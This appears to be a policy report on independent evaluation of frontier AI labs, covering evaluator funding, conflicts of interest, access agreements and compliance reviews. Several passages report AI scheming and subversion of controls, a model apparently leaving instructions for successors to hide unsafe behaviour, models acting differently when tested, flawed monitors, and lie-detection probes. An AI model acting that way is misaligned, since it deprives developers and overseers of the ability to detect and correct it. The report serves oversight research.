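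Philanthropy is also unpredictable and too small for the demand, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Under the plan, frontier companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to provide the first money. Anthropic also says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pool would break the link between one developer's payment and the verdict on its model. But the Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own industry body, so somebody else should decide which evaluators the fund pays.

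### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in pollution control shows how much it can matter who appoints and pays a reviewer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to have a yearly environmental audit, and they chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year trial with 473 factories, about half of which were chosen at random to keep the old system.

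For the remaining plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they visited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, with most of the cuts coming from the heaviest polluters.

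Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new rules. Their incentives therefore explain much of the false reporting, and looking for more honest auditors would not have been enough. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial does not show how much each one contributed.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment would carry over most easily, since a fund can pay for any kind of review. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of qualified candidates, but Anthropic and OpenAI currently rely on a handful of small groups, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A lottery among three organisations is of little use if one sells services to the developer and another has no staff free. It might also pick reviewers with the wrong expertise, such as biologists to examine a coding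 agent. For now, a neutral body could list qualified candidates for each subject, remove those with serious conflicts of interest, and choose from the rest.

Repeat checks are harder in AI because evaluators have no agreed measure of danger like an emissions reading from a chimney. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. A second team could still rerun a test, recount the failures in a log, or confirm which model answers customers' requests, but it would struggle to prove that the first team had misjudged a future risk. That would also make it difficult to pay evaluators for accurate predictions.

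Gujarat's factories also faced a regulator that could punish them for high readings. An American AI developer that gets a bad report from evaluators it invited may suffer only bad publicity. Better incentives would make evaluators' reports more truthful, but someone else must have the power to act on the findings.

### Evaluators with other business

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the day the forum published its letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

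Accenture also makes money by helping clients use Anthropic's products. The two companies formed a multi-year alliance in December 2025, with an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, according to eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025). They also launched what Anthropic described as the partnership's first product, which is built around the coding tool Claude Code and intended for companies' technology chiefs.

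The appointment fails the letter's test, which rules out evaluators that do other significant commercial business with the developer. Separating Faculty's evaluators from Accenture's sales staff would not solve the problem, because if Faculty found Claude Code unsafe, it would still be telling Accenture's clients not to buy something that Accenture sells. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, is also Accenture's chief technology officer, according to HFS Research's *Stress-test Accenture’s end-to-end AI story before it lands on your shortlist*.

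There are still reasons to involve Accenture. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, and a large consulting company can probably expand faster than a nonprofit. The contract is also non-exclusive, and METR has since started work at Anthropic. Warner told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. Faculty may well find faults, and a critical report from it would be credible because it would go against Accenture's interests. A favourable report would need confirmation from an evaluator without such business.

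Smaller evaluators have similar conflicts. Goodfire will use its own platform to debug OpenAI's models and improve their alignment while also acting as an assessor. Apollo Research sells a monitoring product and has worked with OpenAI on training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a new pilot that will examine whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. The earlier research makes Apollo well qualified, but Apollo may also have to judge methods it helped study.

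Excluding everyone who has ever worked with a developer would remove much of the available expertise. A narrower rule would bar organisations that still sell significant services to the developer from reviewing it, and individuals from judging anything they helped to build.

### Past jobs, job offers and rival investors

AEF-1's question about staff who also work for the developer covers only current jobs. Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator who left the company last month, or who is considering a job offer from it, could truthfully answer "no". The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

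Bak-Coleman found both situations in practice. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR apparently didn't hide this, since he cites its own disclosures, but its checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credited a researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR, and the checklist did not mention his former job.

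Former employees know where to look for problems, so they should usually be allowed to take part if they declare their old job and don't review their own past work. A reviewer who is negotiating for a job with the company under review should leave the review, because declaring the conflict would warn readers but would not make it any easier to criticise a future employer.

An evaluator can also have a reason to be too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar the assessment because of it. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence on whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

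The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use an option between excluding people with conflicts of interest and only requiring them to disclose those conflicts. Under their rules, people with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. An expert panel reviewing AI could do the same, although the rule is harder to apply when two or three evaluators write a report together.

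### Working at two laboratories

Developers worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to their rivals. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who has read one company's training code can't forget it when talking to engineers at another. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October included having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from being embedded at one laboratory while working at another. But the observers would learn what the evaluators suspected and which employees were helping them.

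The drawbacks of a bar on reviewing competing developers depend on whether it applies to individuals or to whole organisations. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a bar on organisations would make it abandon one of them, and few groups could take its place. Such a bar would also prevent useful comparisons, because a group that knows both companies' safeguards can tell when one falls behind. Anthropic has already accepted that Accenture will evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

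Restricting individuals would address most of the risk with less burden. An evaluator could keep a separate team for each developer and make staff wait before moving between them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods among its protocols. Small groups would still find this difficult, because their best specialist in a subject could work at only one laboratory at a time.

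### How long reviewers serve

Short appointments limit what evaluators can learn and leave them hoping to be invited back. Transluce's staff have six weeks at OpenAI, and Apollo's team of six has four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating access for that assessment while it writes its first report.

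This pressure affects even evaluators who take no money from developers. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack. But according to Reuters, they said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Paying METR from a central pool would not have removed that concern. Removing it would require taking away developers' power to decide whether reviewers return.

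Long appointments carry a different risk, because evaluators who spend years inside a company may befriend its staff and come to accept its habits as normal. A fixed term of a year or two, which the developer could neither shorten nor renew, would balance the two risks reasonably well. Replacing only part of the team at a time would preserve its knowledge of the company.

### Protection when findings are unwelcome

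Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or it can go directly to the committee. This lets Transluce bypass an obstructive manager, but it does not provide the secure funding or protection from lawsuits that the letter's signatories want.

Evaluators also rely on a company's employees to tell them what to look for, and these employees can lose their jobs. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he did so but gave him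 no details and nothing in writing.

Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In a joint letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also said Wang had told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

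OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Its statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter. OpenAI has not publicly explained what the breach was. It said it agreed with the letter's call to keep working with outside assessors.

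The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but in November the company named METR as one of its four assessors. The effect on other employees may last longer. Balesni said some former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired will probably say less to evaluators.

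Apollo's terms at OpenAI may add to this caution. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. A safer arrangement would give employees written rules on what they may share and a confidential way to reach the reviewers. It would also require the developer to explain to an independent person, such as a board member, why it wanted to dismiss anyone who had helped a review.

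### Screening three candidates

Suppose a neutral body is appointing reviewers for a coding assistant made by Larkfield, an invented developer. It excludes anyone who works for Larkfield or a direct competitor, owns shares in either, or is discussing a job with either. It also excludes people whose employer does significant business with Larkfield. Candidates must declare all other ties from the past four years and may not judge their own work. Anyone who has been embedded at a competitor must wait three months before serving as a reviewer.

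Graham Tully tests software security for a consulting company that also installs Larkfield's assistant at banks. He owns no Larkfield shares and has never worked on those contracts. The review body rejects him as a reviewer because a bad report would cost his employer sales and his managers decide his pay. It can still interview him about how banks use the product.

Priti Desai left Larkfield 30 months ago and has sold her shares. While there, she helped build the classifier that blocks dangerous requests. The body appoints her and makes her former job public. She may explain to her colleagues how the classifier works, but someone else must test it and write the conclusion. If Larkfield offers her a job during the review, she must report the offer at once and either decline it or leave the team.

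**Ines Holm** works for a nonprofit evaluator and finished an assignment inside one of Larkfield's competitors five weeks ago. The nonprofit's largest donor owns shares in that competitor but has no say in the nonprofit's evaluations. The body publishes the donor's holding and accepts the nonprofit, but Holm must wait about eight more weeks. The nonprofit offers a colleague who has never worked at a competitor but has less experience with coding agents. The body accepts him for the start of the review, assigns him to test the classifier, and asks Holm to join when her waiting period ends.

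## What the developer must show the reviewers

Even independent reviewers can reach a wrong conclusion if they see too little, so they and the developer have to agree before work starts on what the reviewers may examine. The reviewers should start from a claim the developer makes, work out what evidence would prove it false, and ask for the access needed to look for that evidence. This gives them a reason to include or leave out each model, document or interview, which a simple list would not. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design of this kind, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

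Suppose Larkfield, a fictional company that makes a coding assistant, claims that its classifier blocks 99% of requests for malware. Reviewers could refute the claim by sending a varied set of such requests and showing that clearly more than one in 100 got past the classifier. They could try this on the public product, but Larkfield might ban their accounts, and they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the model had refused a request. They therefore need protected accounts, permission to send thousands of requests, and the classifier's verdict on each one. They don't need the base model's weights for this test, and Larkfield could reasonably decline to provide them.

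Claims about how a model behaves inside the company require the developer to show much more. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. All four concern subversion, in which a model undermines the means of aligning or controlling itself or its successors. Each requires different evidence, and Apollo will examine all four at OpenAI.

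| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | Access that could yield this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training episodes in which the model earned more by getting round a control | Episodes with their rewards and reasoning, training code, copies of the model saved during training |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A test, perhaps of the reviewers' own design, in which the model tries it | Queries to unreleased models, computing power, the developer's own results |
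| Models never attempted subversion in internal use | One genuine attempt | A full list of internal deployments and a random sample of their logs |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | An attempt that the monitors missed | Raw chains of thought and the monitoring system itself |

A reviewer who receives only the finished model can examine the second claim and little else. Even that test may mislead, because models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI has itself published an example of behaviour that appeared during training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, GPT-5.6 Sol began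 leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

A sample of logs cannot prove the word "never" in the third claim, though a single attempt would refute it. If a fraction *p* of all sessions contains an attempt, the chance of finding none in *n* randomly drawn sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. Reviewers who read 3,000 sessions and find nothing can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that attempts occur in fewer than about one session in 1,000. If the company runs a million sessions a month, nearly 1,000 of them could still contain an attempt. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attempt and that they, not the developer, draw the sample.

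Starting from claims lets a developer limit the review to narrow claims that it knows to be true. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge. An access agreement should therefore let reviewers add a claim when they find unexpected evidence, and set aside time for them to investigate it.

### The four assurance levels

Two reviews can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such reviews apart.

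At AAL-1, reviewers rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This was the highest level that existing reviews had reached when the proposal appeared in January 2026. At AAL-2, reviewers see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, they would rely even less on the company's word, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

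Brundage and colleagues recommend that reviews of frontier AI in general start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies soon move up to AAL-2. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want leading developers to help pilot the methods these levels would require.

Suppose a developer says that no employee used a new model until it had passed its safety tests. At AAL-1, a reviewer might accept a signed statement and look at the test results. At AAL-2, the reviewer might compare the test dates with the model's usage logs and interview the engineers. At AAL-4, the reviewer would also have to establish that the logs were complete and unaltered, which is far harder when the developer controls the machines.

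The length of a review also limits confidence in its findings. Outside reviews at OpenAI range from the six days researchers spent on the Hugging Face attack to the four months planned for Apollo. The six-day team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although it rated their judgement well below that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones. More documents would not have helped the team much without more time to read them.

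Brundage and colleagues warn that a review's conclusions, even if correct, can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Reviewers would examine governance and safety culture at intervals, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for what changes fastest. The access agreement has to provide for these later visits and data feeds, since a reviewer whose access has ended will not learn that a finding has expired.

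### Experiments on how much access matters

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had teams with different levels of access search a model for an undisclosed objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. This is good evidence that queries alone can miss something important. But the successful team had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which made the difference, and some teams may be better at searching than others.

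Goyal and colleagues varied access more finely, training small neural networks called probes in place of human auditors. They changed how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, which was their measure of computing power.

The first task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. In tests on 1,650 small models built for the purpose, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This kind of unfair gap appears in the model's outputs, so a reviewer who can collect plenty of them has little need to look inside the model.

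Goyal and colleagues scored the other two tasks by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A lie detector, for example, gives each reply a score, and the user sets a threshold above which a reply counts as a lie. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but wrongly flags more honest replies. The curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest replies wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

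In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only yes-or-no predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance level, however many queries it had. Adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer, one of the steps of calculation between input and output, raised it by another 0.06. The layer nearest the input later added 0.05. Reviewers who send their questions through the developer's staff and receive only final answers may therefore be unable to detect a substitution.

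The third task involved lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true, with instructions to answer truthfully in some transcripts and to deceive in others. A reply counted as a lie if a model instructed to deceive gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

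| Transcripts used to train the probe | Access to the model's internals | Kind of lie | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | No hidden layers | Familiar | 0.90 |
| 100 | One hidden layer | Familiar | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One hidden layer | Familiar | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | All the layers on offer | Familiar | 0.99 |
| 3,000 | All the layers on offer | Unfamiliar | 0.67 |

Activations from one hidden layer made up for a large shortage of transcripts, and further layers added almost nothing. This could help in a negotiation, because a developer may be willing to share one layer's activations when it would refuse to share the whole model. But the benefit depended on the model. With the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, the only model on which deeper layers kept helping. A rule based on tests of one model might give reviewers of another too little access.

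The drop to 0.67 is the most important result for an auditor. The probes had been trained on models that were told to lie, and Goyal and colleagues then tested them on lies that arose in other ways, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. On one kind of lie, the scores for Llama and Mistral fell to 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Training the probes on more transcripts often made them slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the familiar ones.

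The researchers had thousands of transcripts already labelled as honest or false, but a real reviewer usually has no labelled examples of the kind of lie that matters most. The transcripts came from benchmarks, not a realistic simulation of a model at work. "Full access" meant access to hidden layers, but not to weights, training data, internal documents or interviews, so the experiment did not test how useful those would be. Other methods might do better than these probes with the same access.

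A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. For example, one with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then 100,000 replies contain 100 lies, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of the replies it flags are lies. Reviewers who plan to use such a detector need time and staff to check the flagged replies, as well as access to the activations.

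### What OpenAI agreed to show its four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 grant access according to the task. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, the company says assessors receive resources "based on what each evaluation needs".

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | The four claims about subversion | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, code, data, and records of reinforcement learning with reasoning and rewards | Agreed claims, models and periods, and only staff whom OpenAI authorises |
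| Goodfire | Training runs, to debug them and improve alignment | Model internals, through its own interpretability platform | No detailed public terms, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Samples of checkpoints, training and test episodes, and monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
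| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |

These materials are valuable, and an ordinary customer would see almost none of them. Apollo could use reward records, for instance, to check whether a model gained anything by deceiving OpenAI during training. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run, so it has some freedom to pursue unexpected findings.

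In October, METR published a proposal that evaluators should ideally see as much code and infrastructure as a staff member researching the same kind of question, including the training code and simulation tools. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than this proposal.

The agreements also fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised on 12 September. Transluce says its own access does, and Sydney Von Arx says none of the four can read messages on Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging tool. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio. Korbak is in dispute with OpenAI, but the terms of Transluce's agreement support his view that Altman overpromised, and Transluce has no such dispute.

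Messages and informal conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to write into the agreement. An engineer might mention to a colleague that a monitor had been switched off over a weekend. Apollo probably wouldn't hear about it if neither person was on its approved list, and it wouldn't know which log to request. Slack also contains personal information and customers' secrets, so unlimited access is hard to justify. OpenAI could let assessors search messages about the models under review on a supervised machine, with private information removed.

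Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, defended the depth of access the company has offered, saying it was opening some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models and choosing those that matter most for checking key safety claims. OpenAI also says assessors can ask it for a formal statement about things they learn informally, and it describes the agreements as a starting point in a field that has no standards yet.

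That reply is a fair defense of the agreements as a first phase, and Mowshowitz welcomes them partly because nobody forced OpenAI to sign. But the reply does not reconcile the agreements with the September pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's pledge. METR's embedded staff at Anthropic come much closer to the access that Altman described. OpenAI's assessors see much of the non-public material required at Brundage and colleagues' level AAL-2, but each has too narrow a task to assess risks across the company.

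### Secure ways to grant access

Developers have good reasons to control what outsiders can access. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to reconstruct features of a model, extract some of its training data or train an imitation. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system under strict controls from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers were accompanied on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. They could study internal code and documentation and speak to some of the technical staff, and they found serious flaws despite the restrictions.

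The agreement should address the drawbacks of each control. A developer-owned device makes copying harder, but it may lack the reviewers' software and lets the developer watch their work. Reviewers should be able to install their own tools, as Transluce can to some extent at OpenAI, and keep private notes that the developer cannot read. An escort can protect confidential projects, but employees may hesitate to criticise a manager in front of the escort, so interviews should be private.

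A fixed end date limits both exposure and follow-up. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use, but both said they had not verified the fixes. An agreement could reserve a few days for reviewers to return and repeat the attacks that worked.

Some material is too sensitive to show to the whole team. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members could inspect it on site under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. These reviewers could read source code in a supervised room with no outside network connection and leave with only approved notes. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that the developer cannot share directly. Because a summary can omit an important fact, reviewers should write the AI system's instructions, and they or a trusted outsider should compare some of its summaries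 with the originals.

### Refusals and the duty to record them

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News. That promise is useful but hard to enforce, because almost everything inside an AI company is intellectual property of some kind and Apollo cannot inspect a withheld document to check the reason.

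Reviewers can test a refusal by asking what would remove the stated objection. If the developer says a request is technically infeasible, reviewers can ask whether its own researchers ever do what they are requesting. Giving access in a supervised room may solve a security problem, and a confidentiality agreement with one reviewer may protect a trade secret. Other people's rights can also justify a refusal. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter exempts sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. If the reviewers and the developer still disagree, somebody outside the team under review, such as an independent board committee, should decide.

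Reviewers should also have to record every refusal. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. For each request, the record should give the date, the claim it concerned, the developer's decision and reasons, and any alternative the developer offered. It should also include delays, since a two-week wait would use up a third of a six-week review. The agreement could treat a request as refused if the developer has not answered within five working days.

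Suppose Larkfield claims its assistant has never disabled its own logging during internal use. The reviewers ask for 3,000 randomly drawn sessions. Larkfield refuses because some of them contain customers' code, and offers 500 sessions that its staff have selected. The reviewers accept the 500, since a single instance among them would refute the claim, but they record that a hand-picked sample can't support it. They then propose to read a random sample on Larkfield's own machines after its staff have removed the customers' code. If Larkfield refuses this too, the reviewers list the claim as unassessed and give Larkfield's reason beside it.

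## Assessing a deployment

Once reviewers have access, they can ask whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the deployment is safe. The two answers may differ. For example, the fictional developer Larkfield might promise to test every new model's ability to write malware, then give a model 20 easy exercises, record the scores and release it. Larkfield would have kept its promise without learning whether the model could help a criminal. Another developer might test thoroughly and fix every fault, but break its framework by publishing the results three weeks late.

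*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) uses "compliance review" for a check on whether a company follows its safety framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it can keep the risks under control.

### Checking compliance with a safety framework

A compliance review has a ready-made standard, but someone still has to decide how thorough the review should be. Homewood and colleagues divide the design of such a review into six questions and suggest three levels of ambition for each. Their scheme refers to the Big Four accounting firms, which are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

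| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What can they examine? | High-level sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes | These, plus documents on internal procedures and staff interviews | All of these, plus daily operations and technical systems |
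| How do they measure compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected parties | A summary, with detailed results for selected parties |
| What happens if the company falls short? | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in more key areas |
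| When does the review take place? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company could take the minimalist option in every row and truthfully announce an outside review. In that review, an accounting firm would read some high-level documents, and the company could keep releasing models whatever the firm found. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious options in a first review. Only the more ambitious options would give outsiders much reason for confidence, because reviewers would speak to the people who do the work and a bad result would have consequences.

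The proposal to pair Big Four firms with AI evaluators makes sense. The Big Four have long experience of conducting compliance reviews and protecting clients' secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR know the technology but had never conducted a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in May 2025.

Reviewers also need something they can measure. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and a company's promise to keep one accurate is hard to grade. The company can turn the promise into controls, which are specific actions that a reviewer can confirm. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the company appoints two people to monitor the safety case, reviews possible threats every quarter and holds a meeting after each release. The reviewer then checks a random selection of these controls. A company could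 still pass by holding ten-minute meetings at which nobody had read the safety case, so reviewers should also ask what the meetings decided.

Some commitments are too vague to turn into controls. OpenAI called the risk thresholds in its first framework "speculative" and said it would keep refining them, so a reviewer could hardly tell whether a model had crossed one. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers report when they cannot determine compliance and identify which commitments need clearer definitions. This is much better than awarding a pass, which readers would take as evidence that the company had met a real standard.

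### Judging safety step by step

To judge whether a deployment is safe, reviewers have to test the developer's claims about the system, not just read the developer's framework. They can do this in eight steps.

1. Fix the version and the uses. The reviewers record exactly which model they are assessing, its instructions, classifiers, tools and reasoning settings, and who may use it for what. Larkfield's assistant only suggests code to customers, but it can run commands on the company's servers for Larkfield's own engineers. The reviewers treat these as separate deployments because a mistake by the second could do far more damage.

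2. List the developer's safety claims. Beside each claim, the reviewers write the evidence for it, its assumptions and the conditions under which it should hold. "Safe for business use" is too vague to test. "The classifier blocks 99% of malware requests, including from users who try repeatedly" is specific enough.

3. Check the evidence for each claim. Repeating every test would take too long, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Reviewers should also ask whether a test measures the right thing. A hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real company. Reviewers also look for faulty reasoning, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that none exists.

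4. Run independent tests. Repeating the developer's tests can also repeat its blind spots, so reviewers design some of their own. They send Larkfield's assistant 2,000 varied malware requests, and 34 get past the classifier. That is 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 2.4%, so the claim of 99% is false for requests like these. The model itself refuses 30 of the 34, leaving four harmful answers. The reviewers report both figures, since customers face the classifier and the model together.

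5. Interview staff. Reviewers speak privately to the people who ran the tests, and not only to their managers. They ask which results surprised them, which tests they wanted to run but couldn't, and whether anyone changed a test after seeing the score. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves for fear of retaliation or because they doubt that speaking up will change anything. Reviewers should therefore check important statements against records.

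6. Weigh what you could not examine. For each gap, the reviewers ask how much the missing material could change the conclusion. A missing log from one quiet afternoon may not matter. Logs that the developer picked by hand leave a much larger gap.

7. State a conclusion for each claim and the confidence behind it. Larkfield's reviewers reject the 99% claim with high confidence. They leave its claim about logging unassessed, because Larkfield refused them a random sample of sessions. They then judge the deployment as a whole, which includes deciding whether four harmful answers in 2,000 are tolerable. Statistics can't settle that question, so the reviewers explain how dangerous the four answers were.

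8. Name the changes that would require a new review. The reviewers do this before they leave, while they still remember which facts their conclusion depends on.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can begin with an argument that the developer has already written. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety framework.

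METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that conclusion and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. METR saw drafts with and without redactions, so it could judge what the public version left out. But it was testing Anthropic's argument, largely with Anthropic's evidence, which is a weaker check than running its own experiments on the models.

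On 12 March 2026, METR published its reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, METR broadly agreed that the risk was low but was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the evidence for its alignment, and that some misaligned behaviour might have escaped detection.

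METR's third such review, published in May, covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR again wrote an original review and an updated one, and it recommends that readers use the original, which assesses Anthropic's report as METR first received it (METR, 2026). This is sensible because a review of only the corrected report would hide the mistakes that the reviewers had found.

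### The Frontier Risk Report

METR also compared risks across companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR examined whether such agents could deliberately cause harm within the company, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. It tested the companies' most capable internal models, read the models' chains of thought and received non-public information, including how staff used the models.

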